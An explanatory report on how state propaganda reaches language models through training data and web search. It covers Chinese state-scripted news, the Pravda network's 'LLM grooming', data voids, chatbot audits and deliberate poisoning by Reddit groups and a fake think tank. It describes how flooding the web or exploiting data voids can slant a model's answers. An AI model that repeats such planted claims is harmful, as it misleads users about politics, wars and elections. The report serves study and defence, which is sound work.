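The matches with state text outnumbered those with Chinese Wikipedia text by about 12 to 1 when Waight and colleagues searched for copies of both in the same way. The ratio is about 41 to 1 when the matches with state text are compared only with pages on Wikipedia's own site, but this is less fair because the state text is counted on any website.

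The 1.64% is also a share of documents, not of text. A 10,000-sequence page that reprints a 400-sequence article only just reaches the threshold, so a matching page can be mostly other material. A long page with one short official quotation would not match.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would keep most of the matches. The site with the most matches, which belongs to the Communist Party's Beijing committee, supplied about 4,000 of the 3.1 million. Other matches came from the websites of a biotechnology company and a machinery manufacturer. Waight and colleagues think most matches come from stock official phrases that spread across the Chinese internet, and fewer from direct reprints.

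### Phrases that commercial models can complete

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the second study tested whether their models had memorised state phrases. The researchers picked the 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated articles from other Chinese web pages, and about 1,000 that were typical of the other pages. They gave five models the first ten words of each phrase. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, and the same share or less of the ordinary ones.

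The test was fairly lenient. A completion counted if changing fewer than 40% of its characters would turn it into the real ending. With a limit of 20%, the models still completed about half as many state phrases as they did with the 40% limit.

A model might also complete a phrase it had never seen if only one ending made sense. To check this, Waight and colleagues looked up the openings of the phrases in about 9.5 million Chinese documents. Only one ending followed 44% of the ordinary openings but just 6% of the state openings, so the state phrases should have been harder to guess. The models also reproduced the second half of 37 different three-sentence passages from scripted articles, including Xi's message of condolence to Lebanon after the 2020 explosion in Beirut.

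This is good evidence that the models trained on state-coordinated text, but the percentages don't measure how much of it was in their training data, because the researchers deliberately chose repetitive phrases that a model was likely to memorise. Memorising a phrase also doesn't show that it changed a model's opinions, since a model could recite a party slogan and still describe the party critically.

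### Three sets of Chinese text

For the third study, Waight and colleagues themselves trained a model on state media. They used Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, an open model whose training data contained very little Chinese, so it was unlikely to have already learned from the Chinese press.

If they had trained it only on scripted news and its answers had become more favourable to the government, the change could have come from learning more Chinese, or from reading news about politics. They therefore trained separate copies on three sets of text:

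- news articles that the government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
- general Chinese web pages of similar length, without any that resembled state-coordinated articles

The researchers saved each copy after every 6,400 examples, up to 64,000. They then gave every saved version the same instruction tuning, on 6,706 mostly English examples, and asked the models 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o compared each answer with that of a Llama model that had received only the instruction tuning, and picked the one more favourable to China. If it picked the saved version's answer 50% of the time, that would mean no change.

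After training on 6,400 scripted examples, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. Each example was at most 512 tokens long, so the total was at most about 3.3 million tokens. The other two sets also made the answers more favourable, but by less. The table summarises the models' answers to one question after 64,000 examples.

| Added training text | Shared with the scripted news | "Is China an autocracy?" |
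|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| General web pages | Language and length | Yes, with a government led by the Communist Party |
| Other state-controlled news | Language, length, year and broad topic | No, it has a hybrid system |
| Scripted news | Not applicable | No, it is a democracy |

Other answers differed less clearly. When asked whether Chinese local elections were fair, all four models answered yes, at least to some extent.

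The comparison with other state-controlled news is the most informative, because both sets came from the same newspapers. It suggests that government scripts have an effect beyond ordinary Chinese journalism. However, topics such as "local politics" were broad, so the scripted articles might still have contained more about national leaders. The other articles also came from a controlled press, so the difference between the two sets measures the added effect of scripting, not the full effect of state control.

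The slant was strongest in simplified Chinese, followed by traditional Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The last three rank in the same order by the number of tokens they share with simplified Chinese. English answers also changed, but less. This difference between languages gave the researchers a way to test commercial models, whose training they could not alter. If state media had influenced those models, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English.

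The experiment shows that state media can slant a model, but it probably exaggerates how easily this happens in practice. The model learned the added text last before instruction tuning, and models tend to retain recent material better. The researchers also used LoRA instead of full training. When they translated the instruction tuning examples into Chinese, the slant weakened for all three sets. Instruction tuning also removed most of the product preferences that Graf and colleagues planted, and commercial models go through far more post-training than this Llama did. The main result held in a repeat with a newer model, Llama 3.1.

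### The same question in two languages

The fourth study put the same political questions to commercial models in Chinese and in English. In its first part, nine research assistants fluent in Chinese compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5. The researchers had each answer translated into the other language and showed both answers in the same language, so the raters could not easily tell which had originally been written in Chinese. The researchers registered their plan in advance.

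On 70 questions about China, the raters found the Chinese answer more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons. On 191 questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, most raters found the Chinese answer more favourable on some of these questions and the English answer more favourable on others, so the language of the question also affected answers about other countries.

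The second part used 828 questions about six countries, with AI models as judges. Claude Opus judged the two Claude models, and GPT-4o judged the two OpenAI models. The judges found the Chinese answer more favourable to China in these shares of comparisons:

- Claude 3 Sonnet: 68.8%
- Claude 3 Opus: 88.2%
- GPT-3.5: 72.6%
- GPT-4o: 84.0%

For both companies, the more capable model showed the larger gap. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for the United States or Britain. Correcting the results with a sample of human ratings made little difference.

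These figures show how often one answer was more favourable, not by how much. An answer that added one favourable sentence about a court would count the same as one that called China a democracy. A gap of 84% to 16% could therefore come entirely from small differences or include a few large ones.

The gap is also much smaller than the difference between American and Chinese models. Chinese law gives the government direct influence over developers such as DeepSeek. Waight and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 was more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of the questions, in both languages. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high on 1,200 questions taken from Chinese-language news and also found significant differences. Users who see praise for the party from DeepSeek may well suspect government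 influence, but they are less likely to expect such praise from an American chatbot.

### Questions from real users

Researchers may write questions that nobody would ask a chatbot, so the fifth study used 822 Chinese prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations that users agreed to share in return for free access to ChatGPT, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All of the prompts and questions mentioned Xi or the Communist Party. Again, every commercial model tested gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

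Based on a random sample, an estimated 1.7% of the Chinese conversations in WildChat concerned Chinese politics. Of the 98 political conversations in that sample, 29 began with a request for information or an opinion, and 46 began with a request to write something, such as a school essay or a work document. The slant can therefore end up in text that people publish or hand in under their own names, and readers would not know that a chatbot had written it.

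The WildChat users were volunteers and may not resemble other Chinese speakers who use chatbots. The study also measured only the answers, not whether they changed anyone's mind.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

If state control of the press is the cause, other countries with controlled media should show the same gap. The sixth study compared answers in English with answers in each country's main language. Waight and colleagues included a country only if at least 70% of the language's speakers lived there. This rule excludes Spanish, because no single government controls most of what people write in it. The language also had to be an official national language and appear in Common Crawl (a huge public archive of web pages), and GPT-4o had to be able to translate it reliably. That left 37 countries, from Norway to Turkmenistan.

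The models answered about 134 questions on each country, and the researchers compared the results with the press freedom scores published by Reporters Without Borders. In countries with less press freedom, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable than answers in English. In the freest countries, answers in the national language were about as favourable as those in English, or slightly less so. The pattern remained when the researchers used five other measures of media freedom.

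This is a correlation across few countries, and only ten were in the two lowest categories of press freedom, including Pakistan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan. Some of their languages have relatively little text online, and a model that handles a language poorly might write blander and more positive answers in it about any subject. To test this, the researchers also asked about the United States and China in each language. Answers about the United States did not show the same pattern, so general positivity is an unlikely explanation. Answers about China were somewhat more favourable in the languages of less free countries.

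The pattern was much weaker for questions about individual leaders than for questions about countries and institutions. The researchers suggest this is because the Claude models avoid judging politicians. Another likely reason is that about half of these questions concerned opposition figures, and praise for them doesn't indicate support for the government.

### What censorship removes

A government can also slant training data by deleting text, without writing any propaganda. Suppose that 1,000 web pages discuss a leader, 300 of them praising, 300 critical and 400 neutral. If censors delete 270 of the critical pages, the share of praise rises from 30% to 41%, and the share of criticism falls from 30% to 4%. A model trained on the remaining pages is then trained on ten pages of praise for every critical one.

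Waight and colleagues describe coordination and censorship as the state's two main powers over text, but their first two studies could measure only coordination. CulturaX doesn't contain deleted pages or pages that people decided not to write. This makes censorship harder to counter than propaganda, which a developer can filter out. To counter censorship, a developer would have to look for the missing views elsewhere, for instance in Chinese-language publications from abroad.

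Censorship may also help explain why the general web pages made Llama more favourable to China. The researchers had removed pages that resembled state-coordinated articles, but most of the rest came from a censored internet. Ordinary national pride could have the same effect, and the experiment can't separate the two.

Paywalls also skew the supply of text toward state media. State media can afford to publish for free, and a government that wants to persuade people has little reason to charge them. Many independent newspapers need subscribers, and some, including The New York Times, have sued AI companies for using their articles. Paywalls and lawsuits both make independent journalism scarcer in training data.

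### Other explanations for the language gap

The simplest rival explanation is that people write more warmly about their own country. Chinese speakers might praise China more than English speakers do even if the press were free, and a model would learn this difference from the text. Waight and colleagues accept that their main task is to separate this effect from state influence, and they point out that scripted news changed Llama more than general Chinese text did. The comparison of 37 countries is stronger evidence against the rival explanation. Danes and Norwegians presumably like their countries too, but the models don't favour Denmark in Danish or Norway in Norwegian. The rival explanation could account for this only if people in less free countries were more patriotic online for reasons unrelated to control of the media.

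Using English as the standard is also open to criticism, because English text about China has its own slant, and part of the gap may come from unusually negative answers in English. A post on the blog flyingpenguin objects that the paper's criteria for state propaganda apply equally to American narratives in English-language sources. The researchers repeated the 37-country comparison with Spanish and Chinese in place of English, and the results were similar except for Claude Sonnet when Chinese was the standard. This suggests that English alone doesn't produce the pattern, but a gap between two languages still doesn't show which answer is more accurate.

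Post-training could also widen the gap between English and Chinese answers. If a company's training for balance works better in English than in Chinese, it would remove more of the slant from English answers. State media would still be a source of the slant in Chinese, but the size of the gap would depend partly on the company's choices.

One of Nature's anonymous referees thought the main finding unsurprising, because models are known to reproduce biases in their training data, and cited three earlier studies of political differences between models' answers in different languages. Waight and colleagues replied that the slant might have disappeared, because models use many of the same weights for every language and post-training in one language can affect the others. They also argued that the earlier studies had not traced the differences to state media. The same referee objected that training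 Llama on almost nothing but propaganda is unlike commercial training, where such text is a small part of a varied mixture. Waight and colleagues agreed that the experiment was only suggestive, but noted that state text is not a small part of what CulturaX contains on Chinese leaders and institutions.

The evidence for each step is fairly strong, but nobody has measured how much of the gap in a commercial model comes from state media. Measuring this would require training an otherwise identical model without state media. Even then, it would be hard to remove the indirect effects of censorship and of official phrases that ordinary people repeat.

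### The rerun on current models

The paper spent almost a year and a half in review, its authors wrote on the politics site Good Authority. The human raters compared answers that GPT-3.5 had written in November 2023, and the AI judges rated answers from March and May 2024. The researchers ran the 37-country comparison in early 2025, but on the same generation of models. Companies had replaced all of these models by the time Nature published the paper.

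The researchers therefore repeated the memorisation test and both comparisons between languages on newer models. *Cross-National Audit*, a page on the project's website, lists GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4. The newer models tended to be even more favourable to China when asked in Chinese, so two years of progress had not removed the gap. This fits the original finding that the gap was larger in more capable models. The repeated tests don't cover models released since the spring of 2026.

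According to *Model Audit*, a panel of six AI models judged the new answers, which reduces the influence of any one judge's bias. But some of the judges were also among the models tested, and all of them may have learned from similar text. The original study had human ratings to check the AI judges against. Without new human ratings, it is harder to know whether the judges still agree with people.

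A separate ranking compared nine current models with one another. Each model met two others in each language, and each model's Chinese answers also met its own English ones, as *Cross-Model Audit* explains. The researchers then fitted a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor a score s:

p(A is more favourable than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

The scores allow comparisons between models that were never matched directly, as chess ratings do for players. Two models with equal scores should each win half the time, and a model that scores one point higher than another should win about 73% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked as the most favourable to China in both languages, and its English answers contained official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy".

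### An influence that nobody aimed at chatbots

Waight and colleagues believe that the influence so far has been "indirect and unintentional". Most of the scripted articles date from before ChatGPT existed, and the government wrote them for Chinese newspaper readers. The case differs in intent from the deliberate attacks on pretraining data, but the researchers consider the mechanism similar.

The researchers expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of text on a subject, repeats the same phrases, and uses a language that is scarce in training data and spoken mainly in one country. None of these conditions requires an authoritarian government. To test the idea on a harmless subject, they asked three models in 56 languages when children should receive particular vaccines. Among countries whose schedules differ from the American one, the models were more likely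 to give the official local answer if most speakers of the language lived in that country. But American text had a stronger influence. When the local and American recommendations differed, the models gave the American answer 51% to 69% of the time, which could mislead a parent about when a child's next dose is due.

The researchers worry most about what governments will do now that they know this. A ministry that already distributes scripts to newspapers could, at little extra cost, write them with language models in mind and keep them free to copy. Companies could hide the gap between languages by translating every question into English before answering it, but Waight and colleagues point out that the state's text would still be in the training data.

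## Propaganda sites and chatbots that search the web

State media can influence a chatbot that never trained on it, because popular chatbots now search the web as they answer. A page published in the morning can appear in an answer that afternoon. Much of the concern has centred on the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites that some researchers believe exists mainly to influence AI systems. Audits have found propaganda in between 5% and 70% of chatbots' answers. The results vary this much largely because the auditors asked different kinds of questions and counted different things.

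### The Pravda network

VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed the network in 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. The Australian site Daily Declaration (2025) reports that VIGINUM linked the sites to TigerWeb, a company in Crimea. The sites pose as news outlets in many countries and languages but do little reporting of their own. According to United24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, they copy articles from Russian state media and posts from pro-Russian Telegram channels, often in clumsy machine translation.

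*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, or about one every nine seconds. Very few people read them. Sadeghi and Blachez work for NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, and they conclude that the network is trying to affect AI models rather than human readers. Researchers use the term LLM grooming for publishing large amounts of propaganda online so that language models will learn or cite it. The report also quotes John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow. In January 2025, he told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

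The evidence for that aim is circumstantial. Dougan's remark shows that a propagandist had the idea, but it doesn't show that the idea guides these sites. Their tiny audience is consistent with a plan to influence machines, but also with a cheap automated operation that failed to attract people. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), a study in the *Harvard Misinformation Review*, points out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence, partly to justify their budgets. Sadeghi and Blachez write that the 3.6 million articles are now part of the output of Western AI systems. But 3.6 million is the number of articles the network published, and nobody outside the AI companies knows how many of them any chatbot has used.

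### How a page gets into an answer

Web pages can influence a chatbot's answers through search without changing the model's weights, so a propagandist doesn't have to wait for a developer to collect new training data. The chatbot turns the user's question into search queries, and software selects the passages in the results that best match the question. A propaganda page therefore only has to be in the search index and match the question closely. Matching depends on words and meaning rather than truth, so a false page that addresses the exact question can match better than an accurate page about something related. Search engines also favour sites with a good reputation, but this keeps propaganda out only if such a site has covered the subject.

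Suppose the software keeps passages from five pages. If a user asks who invaded Ukraine in 2022, it can choose from thousands of pages from established news outlets, and the five may include no Pravda articles even if there are ten thousand of them. If the user asks whether Russian troops have taken a certain village, only six pages may mention it, all from Russian state media or sites that copy it, so all five pages the software keeps will be propaganda. Researchers call such a gap in reliable coverage a data void, a term they first used for search engines.

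Many data voids exist because newspapers rarely report that something didn't happen. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a brief from a group that studies disinformation, gives the example of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village that Russia's defence ministry said its troops had "liberated". GDI says they had not, so no mainstream outlet had reported a capture. When GDI asked whether Russia had taken Volnoye, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the ministry's claim but added that every report it had found came from Russian state media. A Mistral model's eight answers to the same question ranged from finding no evidence of a capture to a plain yes.

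Breaking news creates voids that last only hours or days, until reporters have checked the claims. On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, someone posted a video that falsely accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it within a day. Almost 24 hours after it appeared, Google's Gemini, Google's AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation in tests by NewsGuard, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (2026). Independent researchers tied the video to Storm-1516, a Russian group. Jessica Brandt, who wrote the article, thinks it is unclear whether the group was targeting chatbots or just benefited from them.

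Paywalls make independent journalism scarcer in training data. They can also create a void in retrieval, because a chatbot can't use an article it can't open, even if that article is the only thorough one on the subject. Newspapers can create the same void by blocking AI companies' crawlers. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a memo from a Washington think tank, mentions both paywalls and these blocks.

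### Small audits that disagree

In an early 2025 audit, Sadeghi and Blachez tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims spread by the Pravda sites. United24 Media explains that they asked about each claim in three ways. An "innocent" question asked whether something happened, a "leading" one assumed that it did, and a "malign" one asked for help spreading the claim. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33% of the 450 answers. This figure became the best-known evidence that grooming works, although a third of the questions were malign ones, which few ordinary users would ask.

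It is also weak evidence that the Pravda network was responsible. Only 56 answers linked to Pravda articles, according to Riddle, an online journal about Russia. About 150 answers repeated a false claim, so at least 94 of those had no such link. Some came from the two chatbots that didn't cite sources. But the Pravda sites mostly copy claims from elsewhere, so a chatbot could have found the same claims without them. Some of the answers that linked to Pravda also got the facts right, including one that debunked a claim and listed three Pravda articles among its sources.

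*LLMs grooming or data voids?* tested four chatbots with 13 questions seven weeks after NewsGuard published its results. The researchers ran four sessions per chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, which gave them 416 answers. Only 21 (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Five of the questions came from NewsGuard's report, so easier questions can't explain the whole difference from NewsGuard's results. The companies may have corrected failures that NewsGuard had publicised. The paper also criticises NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions and for mixing claims the chatbots repeated with claims they flagged as disinformation.

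All 34 links to Pravda appeared in answers to narrow questions. Fourteen came from NewsGuard's questions, and 20 came from questions that the researchers had matched to obscure Pravda stories, such as one about biological laboratories in Armenia. The three questions about widely debunked claims produced no Pravda links. The researchers conclude that data voids explain the links better than grooming does.

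But the two explanations are compatible, since filling a void with propaganda would be a sensible way to groom a chatbot. The study acknowledges that people can create voids on purpose, and Sadeghi (2025) likewise argues in *AI and Data Voids* that propaganda exploits gaps in online information. How often ordinary users are affected remains in dispute. The study gives good reason to think that they rarely see Pravda links, though it tested only 13 questions, all in English.

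The wording of a question affects which sources a chatbot finds. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an audit for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested four chatbots on five topics related to the war in Ukraine. It collected 300 answers in five languages, 100 for each of three wordings. Sources attributed to the Russian state appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased ones and 24% of answers to malicious ones. One malicious question asked for sources about Ukrainian refugees plotting terrorist attacks in Europe. A chatbot that follows such a request will find more propaganda because few other outlets make the claim. Only two links in the whole audit led to the Pravda network.

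In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions to the six chatbots most used in the United States. As NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) explains, they took 15 false claims spread by Russia, China and Iran and asked one neutral and one leading question about each. There were no malign questions, which made the test easier than NewsGuard's earlier one. On the other hand, every claim was less than eight months old, so the models were less likely to have seen a rebuttal in training. An answer counted as a debunking only if it did three things:

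- opened with a correct reply or challenged the false premise
- analysed the claim or its sources accurately
- reached the right conclusion

The chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. The remaining quarter includes answers that NPR classed as muddled because they met only some of the conditions, so not all of them endorsed propaganda. Meta AI, for instance, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying in France illegally to the magazine *Le Point*, which never published it. It didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation, so a user who read only the first few lines would have been misinformed.

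AI summaries, the short answers that search engines show above their results, failed to challenge false claims more often than ordinary search links did, and chatbots failed least often. NPR graded the links leniently, passing a page of results if it had at least one relevant link that didn't repeat the claim uncritically. Google's summaries debunked most of the claims. Most of Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to, but Bing showed a summary for fewer than half the questions, so its result is based on fewer than 15 summaries.

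GDI gave chatbots a much harder test by building every question from a data void. Claude repeated a contested or false claim in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral did so in 71%. These figures include answers that repeated a claim to question it. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% of the answers that repeated it, or about a third of all its answers. Claude did so in 28%, or about a fifth of all its answers. The 128 answers may cover only 16 questions, if GDI asked every question eight times as it did with Volnoye.

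### Six thousand questions about Ukraine

In all these audits, people chose the questions by hand. In *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) instead used software that samples documented Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news reports about Ukraine, and generates questions from both. They put 6,000 questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers, or about three per question from each model. With that many answers, an odd one like Mistral's plain yes on Volnoye has little effect on the average.

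In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) separately measured how often answers reproduced an argument from a documented Kremlin narrative, gave the Kremlin's view of an event without correcting it, and cited a known propaganda outlet. Fewer than 10% of answers aligned with Kremlin narratives, even when the questions came from propaganda, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine. More than half of the answers that gave the Kremlin's view also questioned it. The models sometimes cited Pravda sites but cited reliable news far more often.

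Greene and Shapiro think earlier studies overstated the problem mainly because they were too small. The choice of questions probably matters at least as much. An automatic sample of Kremlin propaganda will include many subjects that reputable outlets have covered heavily, such as the causes of the war, whereas GDI kept only subjects that those outlets had not covered. The PNAS result is therefore a better guide to typical questions about the war, and GDI's to the worst case. The PNAS study also used automatic scoring, and a large sample doesn't correct errors that the software makes consistently.

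### Latvia's election in three languages

Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) examined AI assistants' sources rather than their claims in *LLM grooming, measured*. Their study for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga covered Latvia's parliamentary election of October 3, 2026. For ten weeks before and after the vote, they put 54 questions to Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search service and Google's AI Overviews in Latvian, Russian and English. They collected 18,263 answers, an average of about 28 per question for each assistant and language. The table shows how many answers cited at least one source linked to a hostile state. The last column's figures come from *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026), an account of the study by Propastop, an Estonian blog that tracks propaganda.

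| Language of the question | Cited a source that a hostile state owns or influences | Cited a source that a hostile state owns |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 34.6% | 17.8% |
| English | 9.8% | 6.6% |
| Latvian | 4.0% | 1.4% |

Deciding which outlets a state "influences" takes judgement. The hostile source the assistants cited most was BB.lv, a Russian-language outlet in Latvia that the researchers judged to follow Kremlin narratives. Other researchers might classify it differently. But the gap between languages doesn't depend on such cases, because Russian answers cited hostile sources about nine times as often as Latvian ones by the broad count and almost 13 times as often by the narrow one.

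The likely explanation is that a search in Russian mostly finds pages in Russian, many of which the Russian state publishes. A parallel study of Sweden's 2026 election supports this explanation, as it found sources linked to hostile states in 20.9% of answers in Russian but in fewer than 1% of those in Arabic and Somali, so using a minority language is not itself the problem. The explanation also fits the finding by Maristany de las Casas that language made little difference among English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, since Russian state media does not dominate any of them.

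Gemini cited hostile sources in 57.5% of its answers in Russian, Claude in 41.4%, Google's AI Overviews in 20% and OpenAI's search service in 16.8%. The supply of pages can't explain all of this variation, because the four assistants had the same web to search. Gemini's rate was almost three times that of AI Overviews, although both are Google products. Each company decides which index to search, how to rank the pages and which sites to leave out.

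A developer can also slant its own assistant much further than this. A writer in the Kyiv Independent asked six AI models about seven well-documented facts of the war in Ukraine. In Russian, Alice, an assistant from the Russian company Yandex, endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 86% of its answers, presumably six out of seven. In English, it refused to answer 86% of the questions.

Despite its title, the Latvian study found little sign of grooming. The Pravda network accounted for 1% of the citations of hostile sources. The assistants drew far more on openly Russian institutions, such as the foreign ministry and the state outlet Sputnik. Such citations didn't increase before the election, as they might have if someone had been flooding the web to influence voters. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants choose sources. They did not fully investigate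 whether propaganda had entered the models' training data, so slant learned from state media could also have affected the answers.

### Citing, repeating and endorsing

The findings that fewer than 10% of answers align with Kremlin narratives and that more than a third of Russian-language answers cite hostile sources are compatible, because the studies covered different subjects and counted different things. An answer can cite a propaganda source, repeat its claim or endorse the claim as true, and each can happen without the others. If 346 of 1,000 answers cite a hostile source and 50 endorse a false claim, an auditor who counts citations will correctly report 34.6%, and one who counts endorsements will correctly report 5%.

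Claude cited Russia's Central Election Commission for a description of how Latvia elects its parliament. The facts were correct, but the choice was odd because Latvian official sources carry the same information. Claude's answer on Volnoye repeated a claim without endorsing it. Google's AI Overview repeated the accusation against Talarico and cited pages that did not mention it. In the tests from Manchester and Bern, Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, but nearly all the links to Pravda came from Copilot.

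| Audit | Questions | What the auditors counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 15 false claims, each in three styles | Repeating the claim | 33% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | 13, mostly on obscure claims | Supporting the claim | 5% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | The same 13 | Linking to a Pravda site | 8% |
| Maristany de las Casas | Five subjects, each in three wordings | Citing a source attributed to the Russian state | 18% |
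| NPR | 15 false claims, each in two wordings | Not fully debunking the claim (chatbots) | About 25% |
| GDI | Data voids only | Repeating the claim, with or without a warning | 70% and 71% |
| GDI | Data voids only | Presenting the claim as true | About 20% and 34% |
| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000 from propaganda and news | Aligning with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | 54 on Latvia's election, in Russian | Citing a source linked to a hostile state | 34.6% |

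A company's ranking also depends on the audit. In Maristany de las Casas's 2025 test, Gemini cited the fewest Russian state sources and ChatGPT cited the most. Gemini cited no Kremlin domains in the PNAS study. In Latvia, Gemini had the highest rate of the four assistants and OpenAI's search service had the lowest. The Latvian audit's use of Russian and its broader list of hostile sources probably account for much of the reversal. In the PNAS study, Claude did best at correcting the Kremlin's view of events, and ChatGPT was the least likely to align with the Kremlin's positions.

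An accurate answer that cites propaganda still presents the source as reliable, and only 5.4% of the answers that cited the most common hostile state media disclosed what those outlets were. Propastop reports that hostile sources appeared in as many as 80% of answers about whether Latvia discriminates against Russian speakers. An answer to a question like that can be slanted by its choice of evidence even if it contains no false sentence, so an audit that checks only for false claims would miss the slant. Greene and Shapiro's measure of uncorrected Kremlin views comes closer to detecting it.

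### A joke about rabies and a fake think tank

Some people plant false claims to sabotage AI systems rather than to promote a government. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes r/poison, a group on the discussion site Reddit that gained 46,000 followers within eight months of its creation in January 2026. Its members wrote posts announcing that Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7. One post claimed that he had caught it from a bite by Vice President JD Vance, who it said had died two days earlier aged 205. For a time, people who asked DuckDuckGo whether the president was dead got an AI summary saying he had died of rabies on June 7.

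Any reader would have recognised the joke, but the search step looks for text that matches the question, and few reputable pages state that a living president hasn't died. The summary more likely came from retrieval than from training, since it appeared and disappeared within weeks and nobody had to retrain a model to correct it, although AdNews writes that the model "absorbed" the story.

Deliberate poisoning seems to be a minor activity even among people who oppose AI. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, studied 25 Reddit communities. In the communities devoted to supporting, opposing or debating AI, data poisoning made up only 4.6% of the actions against it. The researchers still found that Common Crawl, the public web archive, contained 564 documents from tools that feed junk to AI companies' crawlers, and that a released pretraining dataset contained one such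 page.

The Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026) describes how an advertising firm built a website for a fake American think tank, apparently to feed chatbots pro-Israel arguments. A researcher at the Quincy Institute, a think tank, reported that the Israeli government had paid the firm nearly a million dollars through subcontracts. The site published a hundred reports, totaling more than half a million words, in nine days, including 73 within two days. These figures don't measure the site's effect on chatbots. But search software might rank long policy papers highly, and a new site won't be on anyone's list of known propaganda outlets.

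### What companies changed

Most of the known changes fixed individual answers and left the search step as it was. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions on which Bing's summaries had failed, Bing stopped showing summaries for them. Google told NPR that it had updated some of its answers, but objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers had given useful context. DuckDuckGo made a similar objection and said it continuously fixes answers that users flag. The false report of Trump's death also seems to be gone.

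In September 2026, Google and Microsoft also announced safeguards for the US midterm elections, a month before their assistants repeated the accusation against Talarico. Reddit took no action against the rabies posts because it considered the group obvious satire. But it said it had expanded its use of AI to detect coordinated fake behaviour, and that recent improvements had caught about 25,000 fake posts and comments.

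One change does look like source filtering, in which a company removes chosen sites from the search results before the model reads them. Shortly before the Latvian election, Claude almost completely stopped using Sputnik Latvia and the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti. The researchers think this may reflect a change in Claude's search or filtering system.

Blocking propaganda sites keeps them out of a chatbot's search results more reliably than it keeps their claims out of its answers. GDI tested this by giving Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the list, and for only one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed, at 10 of 34 in one condition and 13 in the other. With so few answers, the test could have missed a modest benefit.

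Claims get past such lists because other sites repeat them. ChatGPT cited an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT that an obscure Azerbaijani website had reposted, and EUvsDisinfo reports that Wikipedia pages have quoted Pravda sources. Longer lists would catch more copies, but companies would have to decide whether to include outlets like BB.lv, which operates inside the EU. Counting links can also miss sources. In GDI's tests, Claude sometimes searched the web without producing citations, so GDI had to read the text of each answer to work out where it came from.

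Filtering also can't fill a data void with reliable pages. Brandt argues that chatbots should warn users when information is scarce or thinly sourced, as many search engines do. Claude did this for Volnoye by noting that all the reports came from Russian state media. Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, found in a working paper that AI tools give inaccurate answers more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Wack and other researchers also found that fact-checking articles in the training data may greatly improve models' answers. A rebuttal can help before it enters the training data, because a chatbot can retrieve it as soon as a search engine lists it.

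## Why the skew is found late and what finds it sooner

NewsGuard, NPR and other auditors found false answers in chatbots by asking about claims they already knew to be false. An auditor looking for deliberately hidden or unintended slant has no list of claims to check, so the slant can stay in a system for months, even if thousands of people use it every day.

### Why tests and users miss it

General tests seldom include the affected topic. Yan and colleagues checked the overall quality of their poisoned Alpaca with 218 questions. If one prompt in 10,000 concerns a topic, the chance that 218 randomly chosen prompts include it at least once is

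1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^218 = 0.022

or about 2%. A tester would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of including it even once. The poisoned Alpaca's answers about Biden were noticeably worse than the clean model's, but only someone who asked about Biden could have found that out.

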